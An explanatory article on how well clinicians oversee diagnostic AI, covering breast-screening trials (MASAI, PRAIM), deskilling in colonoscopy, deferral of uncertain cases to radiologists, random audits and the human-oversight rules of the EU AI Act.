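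People may get worse at spotting AI errors as the errors become rarer. Frequent errors can teach distrust, as they seem to have done among the radiographers, but rare ones probably don't, and research on searching for rare things suggests that vigilance falls. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers than when they searched for the same ones in a set where cancer was common. A reviewer looking for occasional mistakes by good software is in a similar position, although the study concerned tumours and not AI errors.

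Fewer errors would still reach patients if a better AI made reviewers more complacent. Suppose an AI makes 300 errors in 1,000 cases and reviewers miss 75% of them, which is close to what the moderately experienced radiologists did in Cologne. Reviewers catch 75 errors and 225 get through. If a better AI makes 30 errors and reviewers miss 95% of them, 28 or 29 get through. Patients are much safer, but reviewers now catch only one or two errors in 1,000 cases. A hospital could use the method of Evans and colleagues to check whether this is happening to its own staff, by adding a few cases with known AI errors to the ordinary workload.

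## Breast cancer screening: large trials that combine AI with radiologists

Experiments with planted errors can't show whether patients do better or worse with AI overall, because that also depends on how often the AI is right and how much its correct advice helps. In two large studies of real breast screening, MASAI in Sweden and PRAIM in Germany, radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it and recalled a similar share of women for further tests.

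### How MASAI divided the reading

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, which is called double reading. In the Swedish region where MASAI took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment, and difficult cases go to a consensus meeting of two radiologists. Double reading finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, according to a meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. It also takes twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Even with double reading, Germany's programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

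MASAI tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reading. The trial randomly assigned each woman's mammogram to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the image and switched them on. The program flagged the 1% of mammograms with the highest risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall the women with flagged mammograms unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but a radiologist always made the decision.

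Lång and colleagues broke down the results for the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Radiologists per mammogram | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Radiologists found about one cancer in every 5,000 mammograms with a score of 1 to 7, and one in every 14 with a score of 10. More than half of all the cancers were among the 490 women with the special flag.

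### More cancers and fewer readings

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the screening results for the whole trial:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
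| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% CI 9% to 51%), and radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings. The researchers didn't measure working time. Lång and colleagues estimated that screening the first 80,000 women took 4.6 months less of one radiologist's time with AI, assuming 50 readings an hour in both groups. The real saving would be smaller if radiologists read more slowly when they know nobody will read after them.

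Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that hadn't reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers would never cause harm, and finding these, known as overdiagnosis, can lead to needless treatment. The AI group had no more low-grade cases, which are the least likely to progress, than the other group.

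### Interval cancers and the 20% margin

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. The number of interval cancers is a better test of safety than the number of cancers found at screening. If the AI gives a cancer a low score and the only radiologist misses it, the woman counts as healthy in the detection figures, and the miss appears in the trial's results only when the cancer is diagnosed later. Detection counts can also rise through overdiagnosis, whereas interval cancers have usually caused symptoms and tend to have a worse outlook.

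MASAI's main outcome was therefore the interval cancer rate, which required at least two years of follow-up. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 women) and 1.76 with double reading (93 women).

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. No trial can prove that two methods are exactly equal, so researchers decide beforehand how much worse the new method could be and still be acceptable, and then test whether they can rule out anything worse. The MASAI team set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20. The result was:

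ratio = 1.55 ÷ 1.76 = 0.88 (95% CI 0.65 to 1.18)

AI-supported reading passed the non-inferiority test because the upper end of the confidence interval, 1.18, was just below the limit of 1.20. The data are compatible with anywhere from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not show that AI reduces them.

The choice of margin is a value judgment. The researchers were prepared to risk 20% more interval cancers than with double reading, or about 35 more per 100,000 women, in exchange for less reading. With a margin of 15%, the same data would not have shown non-inferiority.

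Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening would probably have caught many of the other extra cancers, some might never have caused symptoms, and chance may have contributed. If AI mostly leads to earlier diagnosis, the next round should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

Better reading can prevent only some interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw no sign of cancer in 69% of cases. If the same was true in Sweden, better reading could have caught about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the double-reading group, so a reduction of 11, if real, would be a good result.

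Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity stayed at 98.5%. They calculated sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338 ÷ (338 + 82) for the AI group. Any overdiagnosed cancers raise this figure, which makes the sensitivity results less conclusive.

MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results when these figures came out, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. (The headline is misleading, because screening by definition doesn't find interval cancers.) The trial used one AI program and one make of mammography machine, and 16 radiologists at one centre did all the reading. Fourteen of them had more than five years' experience.

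### PRAIM's larger but weaker comparison

PRAIM covered far more sites and radiologists but did not randomise patients. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, each choosing case by case whether to use a viewer with built-in AI. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used it.

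Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% CI 5.7% to 30.8%); these figures are statistically adjusted. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results depend heavily on the adjustment. Before adjustment, the detection rate was 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rate was 44.5 with AI and 38.4 without. Radiologists could see which mammograms the software had tagged "normal" before they chose a viewer. Some read those in the AI viewer and switched to another for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images of a patient together. The AI group therefore contained too many easy cases. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to give more weight to cases that were about equally likely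 to end up in either group. Several other methods gave similar results, but adjustment can't rule out hidden differences as well as randomisation can. The paper's affiliations include Vara, the company that makes the software.

The kind of cancer found is another reason for caution. In situ cancers accounted for 0.6 of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women, and the rise in invasive cancers from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000 could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a bigger concern than in MASAI, and the paper has no interval cancer results to help determine whether it occurred.

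### The safety net

PRAIM's "safety net" uses AI software to check the radiologist's reading. The radiologist first reads the mammogram without any marks from the AI. If the radiologist calls it normal but the software rates it as highly suspicious, an alert appears with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist must either reconsider the reading or reject the alert.

The alert appeared for 2,233 mammograms in the AI group. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one diagnosis for every 11 alerts.

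Eisemann and colleagues say that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be too strong, because a second radiologist also read each mammogram and could have flagged it. But 204 cancers in 260,739 women is 0.8 per 1,000, close to the full adjusted gain of 1.0 per 1,000, so the safety net could account for most of that gain.

This arrangement avoids several of the problems in the experiments. The radiologist has already committed to an answer, the alert shows where to look, and it appears for fewer than 1% of mammograms, so radiologists have time to consider it. They spent a median of 99 seconds on safety net cases, compared with 16 seconds on those tagged normal. They rejected 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

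Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms in the AI group that the software had tagged normal. They may have missed others because they read these mammograms so quickly.

### How the trials fit with the experiments on wrong advice

The trials measured the combined effect of right and wrong advice, while experiments such as the one by Dratsch and colleagues looked at wrong advice separately, so their findings don't contradict each other. Suppose that 1,000 women have cancer and that radiologists alone would find 75% of the cancers, whether or not an AI flags them. The AI flags 900 and gives the other 100 low scores. With its help, radiologists find 85% of the flagged cancers (765) but only 50% of the others (50). They find 815 cancers in total, 65 more than they would alone, even though the wrong advice causes them to miss 25 that they would have found unaided.

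These figures are invented, but they show that the balance depends on the tool being right far more often than wrong on the cases that matter, which has to be tested beforehand on that exact task. In MASAI, low scores were rarely wrong, as far as the screening results can show. Most women with high scores were healthy, but a score of 10 is not a diagnosis. Transpara's makers calibrated it to put roughly a tenth of mammograms at each level, so the score is a ranking and not a probability. The ranking is very informative, since cancer was more than 300 times as common at a score of 10 as at 1 to 7.

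Radiologists also rejected much of the AI's advice. They recalled only 38.9% of the women with the highest-risk flag, although they were told to recall all but the obvious false positives. Their experience probably helped, as it did in most of the experiments, and it probably also helped that they saw the AI's marks only after a first look.

Lång and colleagues designed the workflow to use automation bias. They expected low scores to make radiologists less likely to recall women over harmless findings, and high scores to make them look harder. Because false positives hadn't increased, they concluded that the scores caused no harmful bias. But false positives don't measure the harm from relying too much on low scores, which is missed cancers. The interval cancer results are better evidence, and they rule out a large increase in missed cancers.

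The AI group's lead in cancer detection grew from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists came to trust the AI more as they learned which recalled women had cancer. Lång and colleagues warn that such trust could become over-reliance.

### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Doctors who rely on AI may also do worse when it is switched off. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

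The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). On days with AI the rate was 25.3%, so AI appeared to help only in comparison with the lower unaided rate after its introduction.

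Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI if using it made clinicians worse at working without it. This could also apply to MASAI, because the same radiologists read both groups' mammograms, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. However, they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women without AI, about the same as the programme's rate before the trial, so there is no sign that their unaided reading got worse.

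The Polish study was observational, and other things changed at the centres in those months. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London says in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. The number rose mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones, although the fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped test whether they were rushing.

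The fall was also largest at the centres with the highest rates beforehand, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change, so the doctors probably missed mostly less dangerous growths.

Osmani doubts that doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have got used to the software's marks and searched less carefully without them. Patients would be harmed either way, but a habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

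A Norwegian trial offers some support for that view. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after giving it up. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
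|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. But the results don't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The trial also didn't count growths under 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss.

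A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI continued to improve. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, points out that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers less often with AI than without it. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. This would be a different problem from loss of skill, and a simple count of patients with adenomas could hide it.

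### Why the results don't carry over to general-purpose models

Sánchez finds the strongest evidence for diagnostic AI in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software flags findings in images, and treats open-ended reasoning as a separate task. Transpara assesses one kind of image for one disease, so its makers and users can count the cancers at each score and use those counts to decide which mammograms need two radiologists. A general-purpose multimodal model answers open questions about any image, and its stated confidence is too unreliable for a hospital to use this way.

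Breast-screening software and general-purpose models also fail differently. Transpara produced no score for 368 women in MASAI, mostly because of software failures, and those women got ordinary double reading. A general-purpose model that is missing an image may describe one anyway (a mirage).

Results may not carry over even to a new version of the same program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of one mammography AI on Norwegian data. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the figure was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. A study of only the cancers found at screening would have shown a clear improvement. A hospital that wants to use a general-purpose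 model on scans would need a trial of that model in its planned workflow, with follow-up long enough to count the diagnoses that both the model and the radiologist missed.

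## Sending only uncertain cases to a person

In MASAI, the AI's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read a mammogram. Deferral can use a score to determine whether anyone reads an image at all. A person reads the cases where the AI's answer is uncertain, and the AI's answer is final for the rest.

### Thresholds, coverage and selective risk

The AI reads every image and gives each answer a confidence score, which the software compares with a threshold the hospital has set. If the score reaches the threshold, the software files the AI's answer and nobody checks it. Otherwise, a person reads the image, ideally without seeing the AI's answer.

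Two ratios describe the cases that the AI handles alone:

coverage = cases the AI handles alone ÷ all cases

selective risk = wrong answers among those cases ÷ cases the AI handles alone

Lowering the threshold raises coverage. If the scores are informative, it also raises selective risk, because the AI then handles harder cases too. RadLE 2.0's handover ranking places models higher when they combine wide coverage with reliable answers.

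Suppose two models each read 1,000 scans and misread 100. They give the same confidence scores, but only the first is well calibrated:

| Confidence score | Scans | Errors by well-calibrated model | Errors by badly calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 5 | 40 |
| 90% | 300 | 30 | 35 |
| 75% | 100 | 25 | 13 |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 12 |

With a threshold of 95%, the well-calibrated model handles 500 scans alone and misreads 5, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is 1%. With a threshold of 80%, it handles 800 scans and misreads 35, so coverage is 80% and selective risk is 4.4%.

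The better threshold depends on how accurately a person reads the scans that the AI passes on. Suppose a radiologist misreads 10% of scans, however hard they are. At the 95% threshold, the radiologist reads 500 scans and misreads 50, which makes 55 errors including the AI's. At the 80% threshold, the radiologist reads 200 and misreads 20, but the total is still 55 because the AI and the radiologist are equally accurate on the 300 scans between the thresholds. Either threshold nearly halves the 100 errors that the AI or the radiologist would make alone, but at the lower one the radiologist reads 300 fewer scans. Real radiologists also do worse on hard scans, so the gain would be smaller.

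The badly calibrated model misreads 40 of its 500 most confident scans, a selective risk of 8%, although a score of 99% implies 1%. At the lower threshold it misreads 75 of 800, or 9.4%. Adding the radiologist's errors brings the totals to 90 and 95, barely better than the radiologist alone. No threshold works well for this model because its errors are spread almost evenly across the scores. A higher threshold would solve the problem if the scores were too high but still in the right order.

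### How CoDoC learns when to defer

A hospital doesn't know these error rates in advance. CoDoC, which researchers at Google and DeepMind published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, estimates them from past cases. For each case, it needs the AI's score from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease), the clinician's reading, and whether the patient had the disease, as established by a biopsy, for example (Dvijotham and Cemgil, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, 2023). CoDoC never processes the images and doesn't change the diagnostic AI, so a hospital could add it to commercial software that it isn't allowed to modify.

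From the past cases, CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinician are right at each score. In simplified form, it defers a case when:

P(clinician is right | AI's score) > P(AI is right | AI's score)

The full rule also lets the hospital decide how to trade sensitivity against specificity. Cases with middle scores usually go to the clinician, and the AI handles those with scores near 0 or 1. Past cases with disease are often scarce, so CoDoC smooths its estimates to keep a few unusual cases from setting the boundaries. The smoothing made it more accurate than a plain search for the best thresholds when data were scarce, but not when they were plentiful.

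*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), a preprint of the *Nature Medicine* paper, describes the main test, which used mammograms from 25,856 women in England. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. When CoDoC deferred to the usual double reading, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9% without a loss of sensitivity, and the average number of readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. This means about a fifth fewer false positives, although the preprint's abstract gives 25%. CoDoC also deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the AI was less accurate, although it had no information about age.

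On a set of American mammograms, CoDoC halved the number of readings and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%. Sensitivity stayed at 96.7%, but the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more miss would have lowered sensitivity by more than three percentage points.

Five commercial AI systems and a group of radiologists read the chest X-rays of 23,954 people screened for tuberculosis in Bangladesh. For three of the systems, deferring some X-rays to a radiologist raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points. Deferral did not improve the other two, which were clearly better than the radiologists. It still gained almost nothing when Dvijotham and colleagues gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by letting it learn from the test cases and choose up to ten separate ranges of scores to defer. Deferral helps only if the person is better than the AI on some cases and the AI's score can be used to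 identify those cases.

All these tests were retrospective, and Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical". The clinicians had already read the images as part of an ordinary mix of cases, and the researchers used CoDoC to calculate what would have happened if those readings had counted for only some of the images. In a working system, clinicians would get only ambiguous images, with a higher rate of disease than usual, and they might read them differently.

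*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system of this kind, which grades scarring of the liver and cuts the need for a radiologist by 73.7% to 92.0%. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at early scarring, a difference that deferral can use. The reduction isn't always so large. The medical-records algorithm in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* had to defer about half of all patients to raise its F1 score (a combination of sensitivity and positive predictive value) from 0.70 to 0.82.

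### Measuring a multimodal model's confidence

CoDoC relies on a narrow imaging AI that produces a score for every image. For a general-purpose model, someone has to choose how to obtain such a score. Han and colleagues compared several methods on 94 multiple-choice cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. They asked four models each question 20 times, requesting a confidence percentage with every answer.

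The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for three methods. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Confidence stated in first answer | Agreement across 20 answers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
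| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The combined score multiplies the share of repeats that gave a particular answer by the model's average stated confidence in it. If a model picks option A in 15 of 20 repeats with an average confidence of 90%, the score is 0.75 × 90%, or 67.5%. This method did best for three of the four models, but Han and colleagues devised it on the same 94 cases, so it needs testing on new ones. Even with Gemini 3 Pro's 0.83, a wrong answer scores higher than a right one in about one in six pairs of right and wrong answers.

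A basic weakness of agreement is that a model can make the same mistake every time. Taking the majority answer from 20 attempts didn't make Gemini 3 Pro more accurate, and Han and colleagues think this is because its wrong answers were so consistent. In the mirage experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed melanoma with no image attached, and agreement would have given that diagnosis a confidence of 94%.

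Repetition is also slow. GPT-5 took an average of 29 minutes to answer one case twenty times, and Gemini 3 Pro took 18 minutes, though about ten repeats gave similar results. Reading the probabilities of the answer words would need only one run, but Han and colleagues didn't test this. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Do a person and an AI together beat either alone?

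Under deferral, either the AI or a person decides each case. A person could instead read every case with the AI's help. In principle, this should be at least as good, since the person has more information.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task. They measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07).

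When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment used an AI that was 73% accurate both at recognising birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People scored 81% on the birds alone and 90% with the AI. On the reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

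These findings are evidence against joint decisions, but they don't show that deferral works. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and their average result (g = 0.22, 95% CI −0.42 to 0.87) is too uncertain to show whether this helped.

In a September 2026 reply, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10. When participants got both explanations and this feedback, the person and the AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone (g = 0.30, 95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, they did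 worse (g = −0.31). No study had varied the feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. Radiologists would also find it hard to learn this way, because they may not find out for years, if ever, that they wrongly cleared a patient.

The best evidence from radiology favours dividing cases between the AI and radiologists. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The history improved their readings, but the AI's probabilities did not, on average. The probabilities improved readings when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain.

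Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own view. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although both views came largely from the same X-ray. If a radiologist half suspects a faint shadow and the AI gives a middling probability because of the same shadow, the radiologist counts the shadow twice. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse this second mistake mathematically and find that the value of joint decisions depends on how much the person's knowledge overlaps with the AI's.

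The finding that radiologists gave the AI too little weight may not contradict the experiments on automation bias. It is an average, and individual radiologists varied widely. These radiologists also hadn't started with a run of correct suggestions, as those in the mammogram experiment had.

Given how the radiologists behaved, the best policy sent most X-rays either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who didn't see its prediction. Even if a missed diagnosis was extremely harmful, a radiologist needed to read only about half the X-rays. The experiment defined the right answer as the combined opinion of five chest specialists, which may differ from what was actually wrong with the patient. It covered two broad kinds of finding and used an AI from 2019.

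A follow-up, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), tested a deferral rule on live participants, who judged whether statements were true. The best rule let the AI, GPT-4o, decide when it was confident and gave people the rest. Showing people the AI's assessment of those remaining statements added almost nothing. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best rule would still send some statements to people but would be barely more accurate than full automation. Their method assumes that the AI's probabilities are calibrated, which a hospital can't take for granted.

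A third option is to collect a person's answer and the AI's separately and combine them by a formula, which avoids the mistakes people make when they combine the answers themselves. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases, in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than people alone or models alone, because people and models made different errors. But a person still has to read every case, so this saves no labour.

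### The case for letting AI read some images alone

These results support a serious argument against requiring a person to check every output. If an AI is more accurate than the available reviewer, the reviewer's changes may do more harm than good. If the two are equally accurate, as on the 300 scans in the example, the review takes time that could go to harder cases. In places without specialists, requiring a person to review every image can mean that nobody gets screened. Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, two prominent researchers on medical AI, urge hospitals to divide the work between AI and radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

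Regulators and health bodies have accepted this argument in a few cases. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) in photographs taken at an ordinary doctor's office, with no eye specialist checking the result. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) had tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%, and it could analyse the photographs of 96.1% of participants.

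The authorisation covers only adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and the software works with one type of camera. It doesn't look for other eye diseases, such as glaucoma. A positive result sends the patient to an eye specialist, so a person reviews those cases. About one in eight people with the disease gets a false all-clear and advice to return in a year. These missed cases are easier to accept because the disease usually progresses slowly and because, as the FDA noted, about half of Americans with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year.

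The World Health Organization has said since 2021 that software may replace human readers of tuberculosis screening X-rays in people aged 15 and over. The X-ray only determines who gets a laboratory test, so a false positive leads to one unnecessary test. In the Bangladeshi data, the five systems missed between 7% and 11% of people with tuberculosis, and the radiologists missed 11%.

Chest X-rays in general are harder, because they can show many diseases. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report X-rays by itself when it finds nothing abnormal. It sends the rest to a radiologist. Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran the software on existing X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and cleared 120 of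 the 429 normal ones.

The software looks worse when judged by coverage and selective risk than by sensitivity. It would have handled 130 X-rays alone, a coverage of 8.5%, and 10 of those were abnormal, a selective risk of 7.7%. Only one of the 10 showed something critical. The risk is high mainly because 72% of the patients had an abnormal X-ray. If only 30% did, as might happen among patients sent by family doctors, the software would handle about 20% of X-rays alone, and about 1.4% of those would be abnormal.

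The software did better in the comparison with radiologists, whose original reports had mentioned an abnormality in only 72% of the abnormal X-rays. The radiologists may, however, have deliberately left out some findings that didn't matter to the patient. Requiring a radiologist to read the 130 X-rays might therefore not have caught all 10 errors. The requirement would have saved few patients from harm, but it would also have added little work.

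### Confident errors and random audits

Under deferral, the number of the AI's errors that nobody has a chance to catch is:

unreviewed errors = all cases × coverage × selective risk

With the badly calibrated model and a threshold of 95%, 40 errors never reach the radiologist, however good the radiologist is. The hospital may not find out about them, because nobody else reads those cases and its records show only 500 confident answers. CoDoC can't correct this afterwards unless somebody supplies new clinician readings and confirmed diagnoses for cases the AI has been handling alone.

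The hospital can get some of that information from an audit, in which a person reads a few randomly chosen confident cases without seeing the AI's answer. Suppose it audits 50 of the 500 scans, and the auditor recognises every error. With the badly calibrated model, the auditor should find about four errors and has a 99% chance of finding at least one. With the well-calibrated model, that chance is 41%. So 50 extra readings are usually enough to tell the two models apart.

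The cases for the audit have to be chosen at random. If doctors send in only the cases that look odd, the audit will miss errors that look plausible, including a mirage that fits the patient's history. Continuing the audit after installation can also show that the software has got worse.

Audits measure errors much better than they prevent them. In the example, the auditor finds 4 of the 40 errors and the other 36 still reach patients. Measuring rare errors takes many readings. If an audit of n cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Fifty readings without an error rule out only rates above 6%, and ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 readings. An auditor will also miss some of what the AI missed, so a hospital needs to follow up patients as well, as MASAI did by counting interval cancers.

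A hospital's response to a bad audit should depend on how confident the AI was when it made the errors. If most of the errors are just above the confidence threshold, raising it will send most of those cases to a person. If errors are as common at 99% confidence as at 90%, a higher threshold won't help much, and the hospital should stop letting the AI handle cases alone until its developers have fixed the confidence scores.

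## Who answers for the error: rules on human review and mock-jury experiments

A hospital that wants AI to handle some cases alone must also comply with the law, and many rules are written for systems whose output a person reviews. The European Union's AI Act describes what that person must be able to do, although those requirements haven't taken effect yet. In the United States, much depends on state laws and juries. Mock-jury experiments suggest that a radiologist who overrules a correct AI warning is more likely to lose a lawsuit than one who makes the same mistake without AI.

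### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places strict duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI medical devices that need outside certification, and systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the company that develops the system) must make it possible for the people overseeing the system to do the following, as far as is appropriate:

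- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

A separate article tells the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

A hospital could probably meet the requirement for awareness of automation bias by running a training session, but doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately after wrong suggestions. The article also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but it doesn't say what share of errors a reviewer should catch. A regulator could on that basis ask the provider for an experiment with planted errors, but the article doesn't oblige it to.

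*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people trust accurate systems more and therefore notice fewer of their failures. It says that Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses such problems. The claim that Article 14 does not acknowledge them is too strong, since the current text names automation bias, but the claim that it does not seriously address them is fair. A more accurate system can still be safer overall, even if its reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors.

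The article has a stricter rule for identifying people at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule helps less than it seems to if both people only compare the same two photographs, because a close resemblance can mislead them both.

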